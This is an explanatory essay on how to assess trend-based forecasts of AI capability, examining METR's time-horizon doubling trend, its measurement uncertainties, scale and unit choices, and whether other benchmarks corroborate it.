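# How to judge trend-based arguments about advanced AI and its risks

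## What a trend-based argument about AI claims

A trend-based argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from a quantity that has changed in a regular way, assumes the pattern will continue, and concludes that the quantity will reach an important level by some date. The quantity can be the computing power developers use to train a model, a model's score on a set of tests, or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Forecasters use such arguments to estimate when AI systems will be able to do most office work or run AI research without people, and when they could become dangerous.

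The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. The paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the paper's chart of this trend is cited by optimists as proof that human-level AI is close and by people worried about safety as proof that catastrophe is approaching, and chief executives have changed strategy in case AI replaces whole departments.

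### The five steps

An argument of this kind has five steps, and the METR paper contains all of them.

1. A measured series. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and ran models released between 2019 and early 2025 on the same set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, had the longest time horizon, 59 minutes.
2. A fitted curve. They fitted steady exponential growth to the series and got a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.
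3. An extension of the curve past the last data point, on the assumption that the doubling time stays as it was.
4. A threshold. They chose 167 hours, a month of human work, which the extended curve reaches between late 2028 and early 2031.
5. A claim about what happens at the threshold. It "intuitively seems", they wrote, that a system with a one-month horizon would transform society, and it might have abilities that threaten catastrophic harm.

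Data support the first two steps. The third is an assumption, the fourth is a choice, and the fifth is a separate argument about the world that would need its own evidence even if the curve were perfect. In the METR paper, the link between the last two steps is weak. One reason for choosing 167 hours is an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people at any task they are given a month to do would have to be able to found startups and make scientific discoveries. Ngo was writing about general AI, whereas METR tests software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote and bridge it by observing that different AI abilities have tended to rise together. Their other reason, which they offer as an analogy, is that a new employee starts to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context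 of a job as a person does.

Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out steps. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists several measures of AI ability, notes their "rapid, exponential growth" and adds that extending them "suggests very short timelines". The critic gives the series, the curve and the extension, but not the level at which anything would happen, so nobody could check the forecast.

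Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a statement in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, completes the argument. Cotra said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Cotra also said that systems produced by a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could very easily overpower humanity in a conflict. The statement makes both the threshold and the claim about risk explicit, but a chart of task lengths can't supply either.

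Benjamin Todd, who calls the METR chart the most important graph in AI, makes a milder version of the same inference. Todd grants that most valuable work consists of ill-defined projects that depend on context and other people, and that current AI does this work badly, but thinks the chart suggests this is about to change. But METR's tasks are well-defined at every length, so a longer horizon is evidence about longer well-defined tasks. Extending the trend to ill-defined work requires a further premise. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that readers had taken METR's study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. It argued that the study had little to do with such AI, beyond giving some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

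### Doubling times and dates

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months goes to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours, and the last doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together. On an ordinary chart, the curve looks flat for years and then shoots up.

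Forecasters therefore plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between one hour and two is as wide as the gap between 64 hours and 128. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, as Lee (2026) notes of METR's chart in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Anyone can extend the line with a ruler, which probably explains some of the appeal of extrapolating trends.

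The extension comes down to one formula:

date = start date + log₂(target level ÷ start level) × doubling time

The number of doublings between the two levels is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and reaching 167 hours from there would take about 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 52 months, until the middle of 2029. At four months per doubling, it takes about 30 months, until the second half of 2027.

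The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting level. A twofold error in the starting level adds or removes one doubling, so it moves the date by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling. Kwa and colleagues worked this through for o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, o1 would need eight doublings, or 4.8 years, to reach a one-month horizon. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

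For this reason METR's researchers care less about any one model's score than their audience does. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, said they had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If horizons double every seven months, the gap between those two figures equals about six months of progress along the trend. On this account, the important numbers are the slope of the long-run trend and the date when it reaches 167 hours.

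ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individuals changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. By the formula, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a one-month horizon by about eight months, and a 10% change in a seven-month doubling time shifts it by about five. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found a similar doubling time despite different horizons, using other tasks for which a language model estimated the human hours. Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) has a horizon of 38 hours there and 12 in METR's data, but the doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's figure for models since 2023.

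The forecast years depend on which stretch of the series is fitted. When METR (2026) reissued its estimates with more tasks, it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and published three doubling times, one for each starting year of the fit. Starting from one hour in early 2025, the formula gives three quite different forecasts.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 1 hour to 167 hours | Date reached |
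|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 48 months | early 2029 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 32 months | autumn 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 22 months | December 2026 |

METR cannot settle the last row with its own chart. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its results page, includes a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and 167 hours is more than three doublings beyond that.

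The formula can also be used to predict the time horizon at a given date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts one such forecast. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart was about five hours. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which Cotra raised to 24 in case growth had sped up. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By early March, seven weeks after the first forecast, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours by December, over four times the earlier figure. The change was partly due to METR's new estimate, but Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and relied as much on reports of AI agents finishing software projects that would take people weeks.

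### A regularity without a theory

None of these slopes has an established theory behind it, as the early growth of an epidemic does. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ. Early cases then grow exponentially and double every ln 2 ÷ (β − γ) days. With β at 0.3 a day and γ at 0.1, that is about 3.5 days. Epidemiologists can estimate both rates from contacts and recoveries, without waiting for the case curve. They can also use the model to predict the effect of an intervention. Halving contacts, for example, stretches the doubling time to about 14 days. Without that change, the model predicts that new infections will stop outpacing recoveries once only a third of the population is still susceptible.

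For AI, nobody can derive a doubling time of 212 days from chips, data and training methods, or work out at what level the growth must slow. The argument relies on the points having stayed near a line so far.

Kwa and colleagues discuss several possible causes of the trend. The computing power behind leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since 2019, and they thought that limits on further growth would slow the trend somewhat. Training models to act in many steps could speed it up, or could give only a one-time gain. They also expected AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and to speed up progress from then on. These are sensible guesses about direction, but they don't include the numbers needed to calculate the trend's future slope.

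Events have since confirmed one of them. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. They found that the line through the company's test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure. Extending the old line would not have shown when the slope would change or by how much.

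The standard precedent for trusting such a line anyway is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate and predicted that this would continue. The feature on METR's chart that The Indian Express ran credits the law with more than 50 years of success. No physical principle required it, and companies that planned around it did well. But the stated doubling time has varied. Moore began with one year and changed it to two in 1975, while *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a computing column from about 2012, gives 18 months. Over a decade, those rates multiply the number of components by about 1,000, 32 and 100. The trend lasted half a century, but its slope, which matters most for forecasting a date, changed.

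A forecaster who doesn't extend trends has to use something else, such as expert judgment. The same column cites psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 27,450 predictions by 284 experts, who did no better than random guessing. Extending a trend at least produces a number that later data could prove wrong.

Even so, the column is skeptical of trends. It distinguishes models based on laws of nature, such as those of planetary motion, from models that assume a pattern will recur, and it argues that most trends break down over long periods because they reach a limit. Transistors, for example, were already approaching the size of a few atoms. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law far beyond silicon and predicted that intelligent machines would arrive around 2030. The column uses his argument, which has all five steps, as an example of overreach.

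Critics of the AI charts more often attack the link between the threshold and the claim. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether mass automation or catastrophe will occur. If Witkin is right, that link fails, but the doubling time on METR's tasks still stands. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real work AI can handle is much shorter than the charts imply and is growing more slowly. Naam therefore also disputes an earlier step, that the same slope applies outside the tests.

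### Seven checks in place of a standard

There is no agreed standard for accepting or rejecting an argument of this kind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the field's infrastructure immature. They say it lacks a stock of resolved forecasts that would show how reliable its methods are, and that no one independently validates the influential models. They want these models to receive the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models do. Until then, a reader has to put together a standard from what careful forecasters already do and what their critics demand. This standard has seven checks, roughly in the order of the five steps.

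1. What the series measures, and whether equal steps on its scale mean equal amounts of anything.
2. Whether the data single out one curve. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, looks exponential in its early part.
3. How the method does on data that played no part in the forecast.
4. Why the trend should continue. Some forecasters fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that one should expect a process about which one knows nothing else to last about as long again as it already has.
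5. Which assumptions decide the answer when a forecast has many parts. The METR author who wrote about the limits of time horizons notes that a single parameter in one well-known model can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.
6. Whether test scores carry over to real work, and real work to harm.
7. Who must prove what, and how much evidence a decision needs. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

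## Check what is being measured

The measurements behind a trend-based argument may themselves be estimates. METR's chart shows a time horizon in minutes or hours for each model, but METR doesn't observe these directly. It infers each one from a thousand or so passes and failures, a set of human working times and a statistical curve. Anyone who relies on the chart needs to know how much the time horizons would change if METR had made other reasonable choices, and whether the difference between two of them is meaningful.

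### From tasks to a time horizon

The 170 tasks in the 2025 test come from three collections. The 66 shortest, which METR wrote and named Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, with tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. For version 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks and dropped 15 tasks, for a total of 228.

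The professionals whom METR times have about five years of experience on average and get the same instructions as the models. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts for the original task set, totaling 2,529 hours of work. When METR has no usable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this applies to 29% of the tasks in version 1.1.

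Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task whose human time is t:

p(t) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The fitting procedure chooses the two unknowns, h and β, that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same two numbers give the horizon for any other success rate p:

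horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a one-hour 50% horizon would have a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. It would fail about 3% of one-minute tasks.

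METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

The last step is a regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date:

log₂ h = a + release date ÷ D

D is the doubling time. The earlier steps do not use release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into its results. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise much else, accept the growth as an empirical finding.

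A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents usually finish several times faster, though people often misread the horizon as the time the model works. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task, though people often assume it has an even chance on each two-hour task. METR looked at tasks between 90 minutes and three hours for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results only on the rest.

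### How precise the horizons are

METR calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from its list, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. The interval therefore shows how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks happened to be on the list.

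The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. It is this wide because the task list has few long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours, and METR timed people on only five of those 31. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

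The bootstrap treats the human times and the shape of the curve as fixed. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow and modestly overstated the strongest models' horizons. In its note on the correction, METR (2026) also tested other defensible choices. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times, published in November, tested one that METR had left out, which was to count failed attempts. METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, although just 286 of the original 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. People who failed would probably have needed longer to finish, so counting them increases the estimated task lengths and therefore the horizons.

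| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% for recent models | METR |
| Use other curves for success against task length | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Drop the tasks that are publicly available | Mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | METR |
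| Correct for noise in the human times | Down about 30% for the leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | METR |
| Count people's failed attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

Correcting for noise lowers the horizons of the strongest models, while correcting for failed attempts raises them. Some of the tasks rated longest are probably there because METR overestimated their length, which inflates those models' horizons. Since the two corrections are of similar size, the direction of the net error is unclear. Most of the changes are also small relative to the trend. Cutting a horizon by 20% delays a forecast date by about six weeks at the doubling time since 2023. METR concludes that reasonable choices of analysis generally give results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more.

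In one test described in the note, METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve has only one slope, and occasional failures on trivial tasks make it shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter one. METR had already acknowledged a related problem in January: its 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because the two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. Giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's standard method did.

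#### Who was timed

Witkin objects that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. The sample is certainly small, typically about four attempts per task, and most of the people in it attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The choice of people can greatly change the measured times. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. So a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. That gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or roughly 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling.

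Whether this damages the trend depends on the form of the bias. Suppose the right human time for each task is c × tᵏ, where t is METR's figure. A horizon of h then becomes c × hᵏ, and its log becomes log c + k × log h. The constant c shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The exponent k multiplies the slope, so the doubling time changes from D to D ÷ k. Hiring people who are slower or faster by the same factor on every task changes only c. This is why the doubling time hardly moved in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis when a systematic error shifted the horizons.

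A bias that grows with task length would change k. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for long tasks are too low relative to those for easy tasks, k is above 1, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the unreleased data needed to do so. So Witkin's objection is serious for claims about a horizon in hours, but much weaker against the doubling time.

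#### Whether a longer task is a harder task

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, log t. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, they replaced log t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data and allowed only to rise. Their fuller version also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, scattered around the spline, and accounts for the tendency of one model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. METR assumes that these attempts are independent, which implies that about 60% of such sets should be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%.

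The fitted spline is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long as another is barely harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two steps are the same height on METR's chart.

To see which curve predicts better, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted each one to four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the remaining fifth. Their curves had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. But most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes recent horizon estimates.

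Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. They suggest that METR may be measuring ability on this set of tasks, in units that convert only roughly into hours. If so, the chart shows a real trend, but the hours on its axis are approximate.

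The mix of tasks matters more for the slope. For models released since 2023, METR got a doubling time of 165 days with its old task set and 131 days with its new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Over the 7.4 doublings from one hour to one month of work, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast date forward by about eight months, even though the models themselves had not changed.

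### When the tasks run out

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly everything on it. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it passes. Without the failures, the data give a lower bound but no upper bound. Lee attributes the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to this problem, and adds that it is therefore unclear whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

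When a model passes nearly every task in a test suite, a handful of tasks can determine its estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 never solved one RE-Bench problem and solved another in a quarter of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved both every time. Opus 4.6's horizon fell 40% when METR left out the public tasks, and these and a few similar problems account for almost all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

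In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that saturation is a by-product of the 50% standard. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved most of the tasks on METR's list in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the chart. Marcus replied that plenty of headroom remains at an 80% success standard, and more at 95%. He is right about the raw results, and readers who care about reliability should want those figures, but it is harder to turn them into a good trend. METR says that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. The existing 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, and METR found that other reasonable curves could double it.

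On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

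The longer tasks supply the failures that the curve needs at its long end, but they also add to the problems above. Timing people on tasks that last weeks is expensive, and METR was already relying on estimated times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again for a stretch, and measured horizons would then shoot up without much change in ability.

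The open-ended tasks have no time axis. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades rank the models but can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

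### Why equal steps may not be equal

More and better tasks would make the horizons more precise, but they would not answer an objection Lewis made in *General capability* (August 2026). Claims that AI is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C, though 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Claims about multiples, such as "ten times better", also require a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has even an interval scale, and that each gets its units from an assumption.

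A raw benchmark score may not be proportional to ability. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not necessarily 50% better. The value of a point can also vary along the scale. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that matters, whereas an AI that made scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts would already be very useful.

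Elo ratings, which come from chess, have better units. The chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) ÷ 400))

In chess, an Elo lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning at any level of play. Elo measures chess skill well because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning at it. Outside games, how often someone is chosen over a rival also depends on how well the judge can detect differences. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose Alice almost every time, which implies a large Elo gap. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose between them almost at random, which implies a gap close to zero, even though Alice is still 10% more productive.

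The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main rival to time horizons as a summary of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines results from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models into a single number per model. It assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models of similar capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. That distance depends on the logistic function σ, which Epoch chose by convention. A straight line with clipped ends fits the data about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864) and would space the models differently.

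Lewis does not put too much weight on this, because ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so the choice of function changes the details but not the broad picture. The scale's zero and unit size are also arbitrary, as with Celsius. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150. Lewis thinks the more damaging problem is that the benchmarks change over time, which matters for whether trends corroborate one another.

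Lewis concludes that the ECI and METR charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, even though time horizons seem to avoid these problems because hours have a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. The two formulas are nearly the same, with METR using log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. ECI reports capability, C, directly and gets roughly a straight line over time. METR reports h, the exponential of its ability parameter, and gets a curve that rises steeply.

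Because nearly every model attempts every METR task, the share of tasks a model passes almost determines its fitted time horizon. Lewis found that each additional 6 percentage points of raw score roughly doubles the horizon. A reader could therefore describe the same progress as a steady gain of a few points per release or as exponential growth in the horizon, and both descriptions would fit the data.

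Lewis also offers an explanation for the exponential that is based on human task times rather than on AI. In psychological research, the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them, and a more able person is faster by a constant factor. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's codebase, though few people would call them ten times as able. If human task times follow this pattern, a model whose ability rises steadily will have a time horizon that grows exponentially.

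Lewis tests whether anyone takes the hours literally by comparing two consecutive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute gain is larger than all the progress from the first computers through Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks this is absurd, since it was a routine version change. The confidence intervals are wide, and on the 80% horizon the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress, as Lewis notes. But the same oddity appears between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, where the intervals are narrower. Multiplying the hours by a discount for unrealistic tasks doesn't remove the problem, because it shrinks the gain and the earlier total by the same factor.

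Measuring progress in doublings is much more sensible, and METR draws its own chart this way. Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings, while GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is about 6. But this scale assumes instead that every doubling is worth the same, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is evidence against that, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

The choice of units matters less if you only want to predict a date. Whether some model will pass half of METR's 167-hour tasks by 2029 doesn't depend on the units on the axis. The units affect the forecast only through the rule used to extend the trend, because a trend that is straight in one unit is curved in another.

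### Whether several trends corroborate one another

Defenders of the METR trend point out that other measures show something similar. METR found exponential growth in several other domains, though with different time horizons, and growth in both METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024. A shared error seems unlikely when two organisations find the same change using different methods.

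Lewis replies that the bend may be an artefact that both measures share. In 2024, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In the same period, researchers published many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the things these models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones, so they spread the new models further apart. If the tests shift towards the strengths of the newest models, steady progress can look like a speed-up.

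METR's time horizons similarly combine different collections of tasks. The shortest quarter are mostly single-step SWAA items, and most of the rest are longer HCAST tasks. Progress in raw score speeds up at about 25%, where the tasks shift from mostly SWAA to mostly HCAST. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed. With ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole task from 35% to 60%. The same improvement in the model therefore raises the score much more on HCAST tasks than on SWAA ones.

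Some of the evidence fits this account. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, shows no bend in 2024, and a set of maths benchmarks seems to show a smaller bend than ECI does. But Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if AI really had accelerated while the benchmarks happened to become more discriminating. The 2025 METR paper also gives some reason for doubt. When Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole series since 2019. An effect of that size from changing task sets cannot explain the difference between a doubling time of 196 days and one of 89. Refitting the whole period on one fixed set of tasks would be a better test.

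In a reply published in Transformer, Witkin objects more broadly that the other benchmarks with rising time horizons have similar flaws. They often rely on annotators' guesses about how long tasks take people, their tasks are unrealistic in the same ways, and AI companies train hard for all of them. When measures share the same sources of error, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

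OpenAI's perplexity series, published in November 2026, shares few of these features and shows a different pattern. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. During the flat period, the best time horizons went from minutes to hours. Perplexity leaves out the later stages of training, where thezvi thinks most of that period's progress took place, so the flat period doesn't refute the METR trend. The two series do, however, show the acceleration in different years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is a measurement artefact.

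### Which conclusions survive a change of units

A trend-based conclusion is worth relying on only if it still holds when the same results are expressed in another reasonable unit, such as raw score, doublings or fitted ability.

Changing the unit usually doesn't change how models rank. GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, come out in the same order in every unit. The exception is METR's curve, which can lower a model's time horizon when the model does better on short tasks, so a narrow lead in horizon is weak evidence that one model is better. A ranking also applies only to the kind of task tested. Hong (2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of ECI met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

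The slope is partly reliable. Doubling times hold up well if every estimate of human time is wrong by the same factor, but not if the mix of tasks changes. An argument can use a doubling time if it names the tasks and years that the figure covers and its forecast still holds with the other published values.

Claude Mythos Preview went beyond what METR could measure, and some commentators took this as a sudden jump. On ECI, as Marcus points out, the same model was not far off the existing trend. Neither chart can show which description is right, because the size of a leap depends on the units, and the two charts use different ones.

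Claims of acceleration usually fail because they compare slopes on different parts of a scale, where equal steps may not represent equal progress. A sudden bend is somewhat better evidence than a gradual one, because smoothly rescaling the axis can turn a straight line into a gentle curve but can't create a sharp corner. A corner must come from the models or from a join between different parts of the test. With a dozen noisy points, though, it is hard to tell a corner from a curve.

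METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the most important current case. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for statistical noise but takes the index's units as given. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also had interviews and internal data on training and computing power. This evidence doesn't depend on the index's units, so it can help support the claim that Anthropic has sped up, but not the specific factor of 1.9.

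## Check whether the data single out one curve

METR's doubling times assume that horizons grow exponentially. The standard objection, that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, is correct because no process can grow forever, but it doesn't establish when growth will slow. A forecaster needs to know whether the data so far favour one curve over its rivals and, if they don't, how much the curves' forecasts differ.

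### Why the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential

In exponential growth, a quantity h increases at a rate proportional to its size. The logistic curve, the most common sigmoid, adds a term that slows growth as h approaches a ceiling L:

exponential: dh/dt = r × h

logistic: dh/dt = r × h × (1 − h/L)

When h is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the two equations nearly agree. The main point of *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* is that forecasting a sigmoid requires estimating the strength of the slowing term, which may not be visible in early data.

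A logistic curve falls below the exponential it started on by the same percentage as it has climbed towards its ceiling, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, the curve is at half its ceiling and one doubling below the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is about two doublings, so measuring a single model at the inflection point would not reveal the slowdown.

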